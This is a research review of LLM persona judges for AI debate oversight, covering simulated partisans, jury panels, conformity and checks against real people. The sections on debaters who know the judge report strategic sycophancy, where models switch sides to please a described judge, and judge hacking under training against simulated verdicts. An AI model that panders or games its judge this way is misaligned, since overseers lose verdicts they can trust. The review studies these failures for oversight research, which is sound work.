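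Models could pick up a caricature of the right from the people whose writing they learn from. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Republicans scored 3.73 on a five-point scale of environmental attitudes, but Democrats guessed that they would score 2.16. Republicans guessed Democrats' score much more accurately (3.96, against an actual 4.15). These results cover only one topic, and nobody has shown that such misperceptions cause the models' errors.

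*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) suggests another explanation, which applies to both parties. Models overstate the answers that most distinguish a group from others, even when most of its members answer differently. If 20 percent of one party and 2 percent of the other want to abolish a tax, that position distinguishes the first party but is unpopular within it. The exaggeration was larger on questions where a party's most distinctive answer was not its most common one.

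### Simulated friends

Political personas can also misrepresent whom people know. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) created 100 personas from an American survey whose respondents had reported how many of their friends and family were Democrats or Republicans. Five open models then chose each persona's friends from the other 99.

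Three of the models, including both versions of Llama 3.1, generally gave personas too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. For the larger Llama model, both errors exceeded one point on a five-point scale. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B mainly gave personas too few Republican friends, even when the personas were Republican. The same persona could have quite different friends in networks with nearly the same overall level of political sorting.

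The scoring probably exaggerates partisan differences. Tonin and colleagues divided the share of a persona's friends from each party into five equal bands. They scored a share below 20 percent as the survey answer "none of them" and a share above 80 percent as "all of them". But a real person with one Republican friend in ten would be unlikely to answer "none of them". The scoring could therefore make even a perfect simulation look too divided, though it doesn't explain why the models made different errors.

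### What these errors could do to a debate experiment

None of these studies tested debate judges, so we can only infer what they imply for debates over contested claims. If simulated groups start too far apart, an experiment may appear to close a divide that barely exists among people. Rahman and colleagues' mainstream and skeptical participants started out almost equally accurate. A simulation that began with a 20-point gap would leave far more room for debate to help one group more than the other.

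If simulated skeptics are too alike, they may all fail on the same claims. Suppose each real skeptic misjudges 30 of 100 claims, but different skeptics misjudge different ones. A group of simulated skeptics could be just as accurate but all misjudge the same 30. A debater would then seem to mislead every skeptic on those claims and none on the rest, and adding more simulated skeptics would not correct the error.

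Linking a persona's opinions too tightly could make a simulated skeptic too hard to persuade. A real person who distrusts vaccines may have no firm view on cloth masks and readily accept a good argument about them. A simulated skeptic may be more likely to resist that argument if the persona treats both views as parts of one outlook. Similarly, judges with injected beliefs apply them more consistently than people do.

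Personas can also change their opinions too much in response to new information. Bang and colleagues showed simulated respondents short news-style messages about subjects such as crime and health care. Real people's opinions on the subject of the message had shifted by 0.10 standard deviations on average. With ordinary demographic personas, Qwen's shifted by 0.64 and Gemma's by 0.45. Using latent predispositions reduced the shifts, but they were still at least three times as large as those of real people.

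These two possibilities may be compatible, because each message presented only one side. A persona could change its position after a one-sided message but return to its party's position when given both sides, somewhat as Claude's persona judges did with their assigned beliefs. To test this explanation, researchers could give the same political personas one-sided and two-sided arguments about the same claim and compare their changes in position with those of real partisans.

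## Can a panel of different personas replace a diverse jury?

No study has yet shown that a panel of personas can replace a diverse jury. A jury helps when its members make different mistakes, and giving a model several personas doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will differ. In the closest test so far, Carro and colleagues found that mixed panels of model judges gained from discussion. But the judges differed in both persona and underlying model, so either difference could explain the gain.

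### Why a mixed jury should help

The mathematical case for juries is the *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each judge is right with probability p, which is above one half, and the judges' errors are independent. A majority is then right more often than any one judge, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the jury grows. With three judges, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

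**majority accuracy = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)**

If independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 64.8 percent of the time with three judges and about 71 percent with seven. If they all make the same errors, the vote stays at 60 percent however many judges there are. Voting lowers accuracy when independent judges are each right less than half the time. Three who are each right 40 percent of the time reach only 35.2 percent by majority, and a judge assigned a false belief is usually right well under half the time.

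Real judges fall somewhere between independent and identical. A standard formula converts n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, using the average correlation ρ (rho) between two judges' errors:

**effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

A varied jury may also be harder to manipulate. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that diverse juries could limit judge hacking. A debater that has learned one judge's weakness gains little if the other judges don't share it.

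### Model judges share their mistakes

Even judges from different companies make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent.

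Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kind of task. Kohli drew those labels at random from a large pool for each question, so the figure applies to a random mix of people. Ten people with similar backgrounds might share more errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that three leading models from different companies were together worth only 1.4 votes rather than three, although each was right more than 90 percent of the time. In another panel, of ten judges built from smaller models, two judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as two with the same style. Those prompts varied how they asked for a rating, not whose view the judge should take, but personas also change only the prompt, so the result is discouraging for them.

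Mixing models helps in some settings. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between answers from models of different families. On a set of competition mathematics problems, three different models reached a correct consensus 16.7 points more often than three answers from one model, even though the individual answers were equally accurate.

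### How people and models voted

Carro and colleagues studied voting among people by forming 72 groups of three from participants who had read the same debate. The members of a group never met or voted together. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent, a gain of two groups in each case.

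Most of that gain comes from individuals changing their minds. Of the 216 people in the groups, 43 corrected a wrong answer and 15 abandoned a right one, which raised individual accuracy by 13 points. If votes were independent and everyone was equally reliable, a group accuracy of 43.1 percent would imply an individual accuracy of about 45.4 percent. Adding 13 points gives 58.3 percent, for which the jury formula predicts a group accuracy of 62.4 percent, almost exactly what Carro and colleagues found. Voting accounts for the remaining six points or so, because it lowers a group's accuracy when its members are right less than half the time and raises it once they are right more than half the time.

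The table compares these groups with people who discussed the debate and with the model panels. "Claude" means that every judge was Claude Sonnet 4 with an assigned belief.

| Accuracy (%) | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Group decisions* | | | |
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Three people, weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |
| Three Claude judges, majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 | – |
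| Three Claude judges, weighted vote | 52.5 | 55.3 | – |
| Three Claude judges, forced consensus | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| *Individual judges* | | | |
| People in groups of two to four | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Seven Claude judges | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Seven mixed judges | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

None of the model panels gained significantly from voting, and increasing their size from three judges to seven didn't significantly change their final accuracy. Voting could add little under this design because most judges had a true general belief in half the panels and a false one in the other half. If every judge follows its assigned belief, panels with a true majority belief are always right, the others are always wrong, and average accuracy is 50 percent. The three-judge panels came close to this pattern, with the majority right 95.5 percent of the time when most judges had a true belief and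 12.1 percent when most had a false one. Human groups with a misinformed majority still reached 41.7 percent.

Requiring the judges to agree significantly lowered accuracy, from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. But Carro and colleagues counted panels that reached no agreement as wrong, and these were 4.1 percent of the total, or about 16 panels. Of the 24 panels that went from a right majority to an outcome counted as wrong, as many as two-thirds may have failed to agree. For oversight, a hung jury is much less harmful than a confident wrong verdict, because the laboratory can send the case to someone else.

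### Giving way to the majority

Discussion among the Claude judges mostly produced *conformity*, a tendency to adopt the panel's majority view. In three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, 25.1 percent of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2 percent of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 53.8 percent of judges in the minority and 5.1 percent of those in the majority changed their answer.

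Judges in the minority were no more likely to keep their answer when it was correct. In the three-judge panels without forced consensus, judges who alone held the correct answer abandoned it 25.8 percent of the time, while judges who alone held the false answer abandoned it 17.7 percent of the time. With seven judges, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 percent. The judges with the correct answer abandoned it more often despite reporting higher confidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive, or that judges commit more strongly to a false assigned belief, but the difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

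In the mixed panels, the pattern reversed. With seven judges, minorities abandoned a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a false one 27.8 percent of the time. The reversal was statistically significant with seven judges but not with three. The seven-judge mixed panels were also the only ones whose accuracy rose significantly during discussion, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Part of that rise only recovered accuracy the judges had lost during the debate, since they had started at 61.3 percent.

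Human groups and the mixed panels reached similar final accuracy, but they improved at different stages. People gained 11 points from reading the debate and nothing from discussing it, while the panels gained only from the discussion. A laboratory that used such a panel to decide whether a jury should deliberate could therefore get the wrong answer.

### Was it the personas?

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the mixed panels' gain to either the different personas or the different models. Each judge in the mixed panels had a demographic profile as well as an assigned belief, and the judges ran on five different models. Every judge in the uniform panels was Claude without a profile.

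A panel that includes GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro might improve because of how those models behave, even if the mixture itself adds no benefit. When judging alone, both corrected false answers far more often than Claude did.

Yet the published figures suggest that the personas had an effect. With only a stated belief, each of the five models averaged between 50 and 54 percent accuracy before the debate, so no mixture of them should average 61 percent. The extra accuracy came from judges with false beliefs. The panel averages imply that about 30 percent of these judges started with the right answer, compared with 4 to 18 percent for the same models without a profile. Adding a profile to the prompt probably weakened the false belief. It also brought these judges' initial accuracy close to that of misinformed people, who started at 30 percent across the five human experiments, though the two groups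 may not have gotten the same questions right.

If so, the personas may have helped without contributing any new perspective. More than half the mixed judges were right after the debate, so judges that switched to the majority's answer were more often switching to the correct one. Larger correct majorities might also explain why minorities with the false answer switched so often.

An experiment to separate these explanations would vary personas and models independently. It would also include panels in which every judge has the same persona, because having any persona may matter more than having different ones.

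| | No persona | One shared persona | Different personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Tested, with Claude only | Not tested | Not tested |
| Several models | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |

The existing comparison covers only two opposite corners of the table. Filling in the other cells would require using the same debates and assigned beliefs in every cell, and repeating the top row with each of the five models. Experimenters should also test voting, which Carro and colleagues never tried with mixed panels, and record which questions each judge gets wrong. If different personas bring different perspectives, the judges' errors should be less correlated than in panels with one shared persona, but if a profile merely weakens the assigned belief, a shared persona should work about as well.

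Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made a similar separation on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. They used teams drawn from 23 open models, most of them small. Team members answered separately, read one another's answers over two more rounds, and then voted. The personas represented styles of reasoning, such as that of a Zen master who speaks in riddles.

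Personas made the teams worse. On common-sense questions, teams with three nearly identical personas scored 7.3 points lower than teams that held the same discussion without personas, and teams with three very different personas scored 4.4 points lower. A diverse jury needs members who disagree at first, but making the personas more varied didn't make the members' first answers disagree more. Mixing models didn't lower scores in this way, but a team's accuracy depended on how capable its members were, not on how varied they were. The mixed teams also did slightly better when Ferreira and colleagues skipped the discussion and took a majority vote of nine separate answers from the same models.

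Other tests of personas and prompts also found little benefit. In *MARS* (2025), giving reviewers roles such as "conservative" and "aggressive" improved results only marginally, and on only one test, and the aggressive reviewers often criticised correct answers. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used panels of 16 votes to predict which version of a product real users would respond to better. Panels that mixed two models or two prompts did about as well as uniform ones.

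None of these judges was assigned a belief to defend, so the results don't establish what happened in Carro and colleagues' panels. The negative effect of a persona in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment was also smaller in more capable models, and it might disappear in the strongest ones.

### Persona panels compared with real people

The best result for a persona panel comes from judging the design of AI-generated interfaces. In *Beyond a Single Judge*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected five human ratings for each of 7,000 screenshots and compared the averages with ratings from Claude Opus 4.6. A single rating by the model correlated with the human average at 0.716. Averaging five ratings from differently worded prompts raised the correlation to 0.789, and a panel of five personas reached 0.922.

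This gain can't come from mixing models, because every panelist used the same one. But the personas weren't only different from each other. Each also came with a set of earlier answers in character, the panelists discussed their ratings, and the final average gave more weight to those with relevant experience. Comparing the panel with five copies of one persona, treated the same way, would show how much the variety contributed. Wu and colleagues also measured agreement with average ratings of quality, which is a different task from predicting how a jury would rule on a disputed claim.

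In other settings, simulated people barely differ from one another, even less than simulated members of the same political party do. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), models played individual users choosing where to click first on a screen. Across many personas, the models chose an average of only 1.16 different options per task. Their choices also matched real people's less well than the answers produced by a single prompt representing the whole group.

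Personas can widen the range of opinions when a question is open-ended. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that most of the increase came from adding a basic persona, and that a broader pool of personas mattered more than adding detail to each one. But this wider range may not match the range found among people. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) found that personas didn't consistently bring judgments of search results closer to human ones, and that they moved Llama-3.1-8B's judgments further away in nearly every role.

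*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) also simulated jurors with varied profiles in criminal cases. They reproduced some findings from legal psychology, including that early impressions are hard to change. The experiment ended before the jurors deliberated, so it can't show whether they would reach the same verdict as a real jury.

### Juries of people and models

A laboratory could instead add models to a human jury. Carro and colleagues had 105 people each discuss a debate with two model judges, one arguing for the true statement and one for the false. The models had demographic personas, and the experimenters didn't tell participants who or what they were talking to. During the discussion, people's accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, an increase that could easily be chance, and their average confidence rose from 71 to 76.

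The model judges did worse than people. During the discussion, accuracy fell from 98.8 to 88.4 percent among models assigned a true belief and from 32.6 to 24.4 percent among those assigned a false one. Misinformed people ended at 41.7 percent.

Carro and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts that is more favourable to mixed groups. Groups of 2 to 16 that combined people and models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. The models were individually more accurate and the people were more varied, so they complemented each other. If this also holds for debates, a few human jurors could add variety that a panel of personas lacks, and would cost far less than a full human jury.

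## What happens when debaters know whom the judge is playing?

Debaters adapt to the judge they expect, and sometimes even argue against their own view. It is much less clear whether this makes the judge's verdicts worse. Rahman and colleagues found that the judge was about as accurate when debaters knew its persona as when they didn't.

In the known-persona condition, the debaters received the judge's persona in their prompt, with instructions to use it to their advantage. In the hidden-persona condition, they had no information about the judge. Persona judges were right in 78.5 percent of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3 percent when they didn't.

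Those percentages fit 190 and 187 correct verdicts out of 242, a difference of three. With two independent sets of that size, chance often produces a gap of four points. A claim-by-claim comparison would be more sensitive, but even if only three verdicts differed between the conditions, all three would favour the same condition by chance one time in four. Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona judges are promising "particularly when debates are personalized to judge characteristics", but a difference of three verdicts is too small to support the claim about personalization.

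For consultancy, the paper shows the persona judges' accuracy only in a chart, without exact figures, but its text implies a range for each condition. Every kind of judge did better after debate than after consultancy, by at most 19.0 points (for Qwen2.5-7B). Persona judges must therefore have scored between 59.5 and 78.5 percent after consultancy when the adviser knew the persona, and between 58.3 and 77.3 percent when it didn't. These ranges are too wide to show whether accuracy differed between the two conditions, and the paper reports no test of that difference under either protocol.

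### Why accuracy can hide adaptation

The debaters may have used the persona even though accuracy was similar. Both knew it, so each could have become more persuasive without changing who won. The published figures also combine mainstream and skeptical personas. Knowing the persona might help the honest debater with one group and the dishonest debater with the other, and the average would not show either effect.

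Average accuracy is just as uninformative in consultancy, where a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 50 percent. If knowing the persona helped advisers raise both acceptance rates from 70 to 80 percent, the judge's average accuracy would still be 50 percent. An experimenter would need to count how often advisers arguing for wrong answers succeed when they know the persona and when they don't.

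The judges may also have revealed their hidden personas when they questioned the debaters between rounds, since a question about vaccine safety can reveal a lot about the person asking it. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a persuader can gain from such clues. Models tried to change the mind of a simulated client in debates, counselling sessions and everyday requests, and another model scored their success from 1 to 9. Giving the persuader the client's profile raised the scores of ten models by 18 percent on average. The researchers tried other profiles with two of the models.

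| Profile given to the persuader | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 4.47 |
| A very different client's | 3.74 | 4.56 |
| Inferred from the conversation | 4.26 | 5.05 |
| The client's own | 4.80 | 5.30 |

A wrong profile had little effect, so the benefit came from the information and not just from a longer prompt. DeepSeek got about 70 percent of the real profile's benefit from one that a small trained model had inferred from the conversation. These gains probably overstate what a persuader could achieve with a real person, because the simulated client was acting out its profile, and no description of a real person is as complete a guide to their behaviour.

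### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Rahman and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so the debaters could adapt only their arguments. In an earlier experiment by the team behind the mixed panels, debaters could also choose what to argue for. That experiment, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

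The researchers first measured the views of four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model every question several times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145 questions. They call this a relatively weak test of belief, but the models' answers were very stable.

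They then wrote a description of a judge who would probably hold the opposite view. For example, if the model put duty before revenge in a dilemma, the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked it to choose a side to defend.

All four models abandoned their own view much more often when the prompt described such a judge than when it described none, in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Without a description, they rarely changed sides. Claude and Gemini switched more readily when they would be the only adviser, while the two OpenAI models switched more readily when they would face an opponent.

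Carro and colleagues interpret the switching as strategic sycophancy. The strategy was sensible, since the models had been told to win. But the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was not the one they prepared for. It had no persona and was told to stay objective. The experiment therefore shows that models will change sides to please a judge, but not whether doing so works on a judge who holds the described views.

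### The believed side won more often

The researchers rated the debaters with the Elo system, which chess players use to compare strength. The difference between two ratings, E₁ and E₂, predicts how often the first debater beats the second:

**P(first debater wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))**

| Debater | Rating when both wrote at once | Rating when they took turns |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 110.7 | 107.6 |
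| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

When both debaters wrote at the same time, o3's rating was 199 points above Gemini's. With that gap, o3 would be expected to win 76 percent of their debates, and it won 80 percent.

Carro and colleagues tested whether belief mattered by giving each model two ratings, one for debates in which it argued for its own view and one for debates in which it argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for their own views. The same was true in consultancy, whether the adviser chose its side or the experimenters assigned it. The researchers take this as support for the premise behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

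A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' views. Almost any assistant would give the same answer to many of the dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also tended to choose the same side whichever model argued for it. On average, it gave its more common verdict 84.5 percent of the time when debaters wrote simultaneously, 85.9 percent when they took turns and 77.7 percent in consultancy. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a lot, but they didn't measure them. If the judge usually agreed with the debaters, a model defending its own view was also defending the judge's, and would win more often even if belief had no effect on how well it argued. Repeating the analysis on questions where the judge disagreed with the debaters would distinguish between the two explanations.

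That explanation also makes sense of the study's oddest result. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments written by one model on the same question, one for that model's own view and one against it. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. In the turn-taking debates, it also rated them as slightly more aggressive, choosing them as the less aggressive of the pair 46 percent of the time.

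Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort, which tends to make people's stories longer and more elaborate, but they doubt that the same is true of AI. Another possible explanation is that a debater with the less popular side has to work harder to persuade the judge, and can argue better and still lose.

### The advantage of speaking second

When debaters took turns, the second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and also had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 such debates. The second speaker would win about 145 of them if speaking second gave no advantage, and about 163 wins would be enough for statistical significance. In five of the six pairs, all except o3 against Gemini, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

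Speaking order may not fully explain the results, because the first speaker also chose its side. For the second debate on each question, the models swapped places and the new first speaker made its own choice. If both models chose the side that suited the described judge, that side always went first. The second speaker then had to argue the side that the models believed, and that the actual judge probably preferred. Assigning sides at random would remove this problem, but swapping places does not.

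### Adapting to a label or to an opinion

The persona descriptions in Rahman and colleagues' debates covered both who the judge was and what the judge thought. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about American policy, each with evidence for both the left and the right. Some prompts gave only the user's identity, as one of nine political types such as "Committed Conservatives". Others gave only the user's opinion, and the rest gave both or neither.

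A panel of three models, two also among the 13 tested, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The table shows the gap between how far right and how far left each kind of information could move three of the tested models. A negative figure means the model moved away from the user's opinion.

| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
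| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

An identity label alone significantly shifted all 13 models. The models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76), although 13 models are too few to establish the exact order. With both in the prompt, the average shift ranged from 3.8 to 7.1 points across models, less than the 6.6 to 10.5 that adding the separate shifts would give.

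Sometimes the user's label had more effect than the opinion the user expressed. When a user labelled as a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning view, Kimi-K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right. A debater that behaved this way would misjudge a Republican who trusts masks and argue to a stereotype instead, even with the judge's answer about masks in its prompt. GPT-4o, the debater in the COVID-19 experiment, was not among the models tested, so how much labels and opinions each affect it is unknown.

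Adaptation to a label is also harder to notice. With no information about the user, 18 percent of comments treated one position as the only defensible one. That share rose to 38 percent when the user gave an opinion, but only to 30 percent when the prompt gave an identity. The share that left out one side's facts rose from 9 percent to 28 percent with an opinion and 20 percent with an identity.

Fu and colleagues also assigned five models political personas of their own. The personas changed where the models' comments started on the scale but explained at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far the user's information moved those comments. Playing a committed partisan evidently does little to reduce a model's tendency to adjust its comments to suit the user.

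The scores are only a rough guide, since the model judges' ratings correlated at 0.63 with human ratings on a sample of 100 comments. The task was also analysis rather than debate, and the prompt gave the models no reason to persuade anyone. They adapted anyway, which suggests that debaters would adapt even without an instruction to exploit the persona.

### What training against a persona judge would teach

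None of these studies trained debaters on a persona judge's verdicts, so the effects of such training can only be inferred. Training would reinforce whatever wins the simulated judge's verdict. This would help debaters persuade real people only where people and the simulation respond alike, and the two already differ in which arguments persuade them.

Han and colleagues provide two rough measures of how closely simulated people match real ones. Five people held 50 conversations with a persuader, which also talked to simulations built from those people's profiles. Its persuasion scores with the people and with their simulations correlated at 0.45. The researchers also had simulated clients write the last reply in real Reddit debates, and scored how persuaded the clients seemed. A debate that had changed the poster's mind scored higher than one that hadn't about 67 percent of the time. The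 figure was 60.5 percent when the simulated clients had no profile, and guessing would give 50 percent.

If a correlation of 0.45 held for individual arguments and the relationship were linear, an argument two standard deviations more persuasive than average to the simulation would be only 0.9 standard deviations more persuasive to people. Training would probably do worse, because judge hacking would favour arguments that exploit quirks of the simulation that people don't share. The debaters' win rate would keep rising even after they stopped getting better at persuading people, and no one could tell this from the simulated verdicts.

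Showing debaters the persona could help them exploit the judge, since they could learn which arguments work on each trait in the description. If the model caricatures rural conservatives, debaters would learn to persuade the caricature rather than real rural conservatives. Hiding the persona and changing it between debates should favour arguments that work on many simulated judges. But debaters could still exploit any weakness the personas share, because one model plays them all.

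Letting debaters choose their sides also risks leaving the true answer undefended. If the judge distrusts vaccines, for example, both debaters might prefer to argue that vaccines don't work. Assigning the sides guarantees that one of them defends the true answer.

A possible remedy for pandering is to describe one judge to the debaters and let another decide, as happened in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Debaters who argued against their own view won less often in that experiment, so under training, changing sides to please the described judge would have lowered their reward. Debaters trained this way might learn to stop pandering, but they might also learn to ignore all descriptions of the judge, including those that would help them explain a true answer to someone who doubts it.

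## What improves a simulated judge, and how should it be checked against people?

Showing a model a person's earlier judgments and the reasons for them improves a simulation more reliably than describing the person does. The gains so far are modest, and they look larger than they are unless researchers compare the simulation with simple alternatives, such as always predicting the person's most common answer.

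### Learning from past judgments

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies. They chose the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmless reply in the other, and could call the replies equal in either task. Each task had 21 annotators who judged 100 pairs each, for 4,200 judgments across both tasks. The software logged clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards, the annotators watched a replay of each session and explained their thinking aloud.

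To simulate an annotator, the researchers gave a model one to eight of that person's past judgments, sometimes with the interface records, the spoken reasons or both. The model then predicted which of two replies the person would prefer, if either. The table shows how often the predictions matched the person's judgments on 60 other pairs, averaged over four models.

| Information in the prompt | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
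|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Past judgments | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Past judgments and interface records | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Past judgments and reasons | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| All three | 46.9 | 51.0 |

Giving the simulated judge a person's spoken reasons helped, but giving it records of how they used the interface mostly hurt. He et al. suggest that spoken reasons give the model the person's criteria in a form it can use, while mouse movements are only loosely related to what the person was thinking. A summary of the records, such as how long the person spent on each reply, might work better than the raw log.

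The best combination for harmlessness was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons. It matched people 58.1 percent of the time, 9.9 points more than the same model with no examples. On helpfulness it gained 5.8 points, to 55.8 percent. But the researchers tried 64 combinations on the same judgments, so some of the best one's lead is probably luck. After they corrected for the number of combinations, only three results on harmlessness and none on helpfulness differed significantly from the same model's results without examples.

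He and colleagues also ran a control that the COVID-19 debates lacked, in which they replaced the person's examples with another annotator's. The person's own examples worked better, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the model was learning something about the individual.

The model didn't learn much from the examples, though. A rule that always predicted each person's most common answer did about as well as the average simulation, with no significant difference on either task. Part of what the model learned may have been how often to call a tie. People called ties in 44 percent of harmlessness judgments and 31 percent of helpfulness judgments, but without examples no model did so more than 4 percent of the time. When a person disagreed with the majority of annotators, the simulation matched that person's answer 37 percent of the time on harmlessness and 36 percent on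 helpfulness, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among three answers.

The study did not measure how consistently people repeat their own judgments, but we can estimate from its figures how often two annotators agree. Three people judged each pair of replies. Where at least two of them agreed, individual annotators differed from the majority 20.2 percent of the time on harmlessness and 23.3 percent on helpfulness. Because a lone dissenter disagrees with both of the others, two annotators picked at random would disagree about twice that often, and so would agree on about 60 percent of pairs for harmlessness and 53 percent for helpfulness. On the same pairs, the average simulation matched people 49.0 percent of the time on harmlessness and 52.7 percent on helpfulness. It therefore agreed with people about as often as another annotator would on helpfulness, but clearly less often on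 harmlessness.

The simulation was least accurate for people who often disagreed with other annotators and, on helpfulness, for those who often called a tie. The correlation between accuracy and a person's disagreement with others was −0.68 on helpfulness and −0.46 on harmlessness. For a person's rate of ties, it was −0.89 on helpfulness and −0.27 on harmlessness. This suggests that people who reject a consensus may also be hard to simulate, although disagreeing about chatbot replies is different from distrusting vaccines.

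Reasons are slow to collect. People took just under a minute to make a judgment and about five more to explain it. Debate experiments could avoid most of that extra time, because their participants often explain their verdicts anyway. Rahman and colleagues' participants judged nearly nine debates each and wrote a few lines after every one. A persona used to simulate a participant's verdict on one debate could include that person's verdicts and explanations from the others, without any new data collection.

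A model can also write the reasons itself. *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* (Joshi, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had models invent a plausible explanation for each of a person's past answers, based for example on personality traits or life experiences. Adding these explanations improved predictions of survey answers and film ratings. In a small pilot, they worked nearly as well as explanations that people had written. An invented explanation contains no new facts about the person, so some of the benefit of real reasons may come from having the model read a fuller interpretation of the same answers.

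### Values, identity and certainty

A long record of past judgments is hard for a person to inspect, so Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tried compressing it. One model read a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model, trained for the task, used the description to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers measured how much the description helped:

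**information = average loss without the description − average loss with it**

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. Raising that probability from 50 to 60 percent lowers the loss by 0.18. In the four larger datasets, value profiles kept more than 70 percent of the information in the past ratings. Demographic details added little, except in a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation was highly predictive and demographics did better than value profiles. Party may therefore be worth keeping in a persona for questions about vaccines, even if age and education add nothing.

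The values in these profiles came from people's ratings, so the study can't show how well a simulation would work if people stated their values in a questionnaire. It does suggest that a laboratory may not always need a separate persona for each participant. For the political survey and a set of chatbot safety ratings, sorting people into two value profiles kept more than half of the usable information, and eight profiles did about as well as individual ones. People were harder to group by their moral judgments and hate speech ratings.

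Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a model on individuals' judgments instead of putting them in the prompt. They used 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people and labelled each rating with either the rater's demographic details or an identification number. The identification number improved predictions much more. Demographics seemed to help too, but mainly for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, so that the details worked as an identification number. When they tested the model on people whose ratings were not in its training data, neither kind of label helped. A detailed profile can therefore look informative because it identifies someone whose judgments the model was trained on.

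An earlier approach was to let the model report when it was unsure. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) found that models, including GPT-4, predicted individuals' preferences unreliably, which they attributed to sparse personas. But when the model was highly certain, it was right about 80 percent of the time, better than human volunteers predicting the same people's choices. A laboratory could therefore send uncertain cases to real people. It would have to ask how sure the model is that the person would give this verdict, not how sure the persona is that the claim is true. Carro and colleagues' erroneous judges tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

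### Checking a persona judge, in order

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its simulated skeptics can replace real ones in judging debates about COVID-19. It should choose the prompt using one set of participants and claims, then run the checks on another. Every judge, human or simulated, should read the same finished debates. The checks could go in the following order, so that the laboratory can drop a judge that fails an easy check before running the expensive ones.

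1. Compare the persona judge with cheaper predictors. These should include a default judge, a judge with a different participant's persona, and a rule that simply repeats the participant's first verdict. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, that rule would have matched mainstream judges 76 percent of the time and skeptics 72 percent. The persona judges, which had no access to the first verdicts, managed only 67 and 65 percent.

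2. Correct the agreement rate for chance, and for the agreement that comes from both judges usually being right. For questions of taste, compare the spread of the simulated verdicts with the spread among people.

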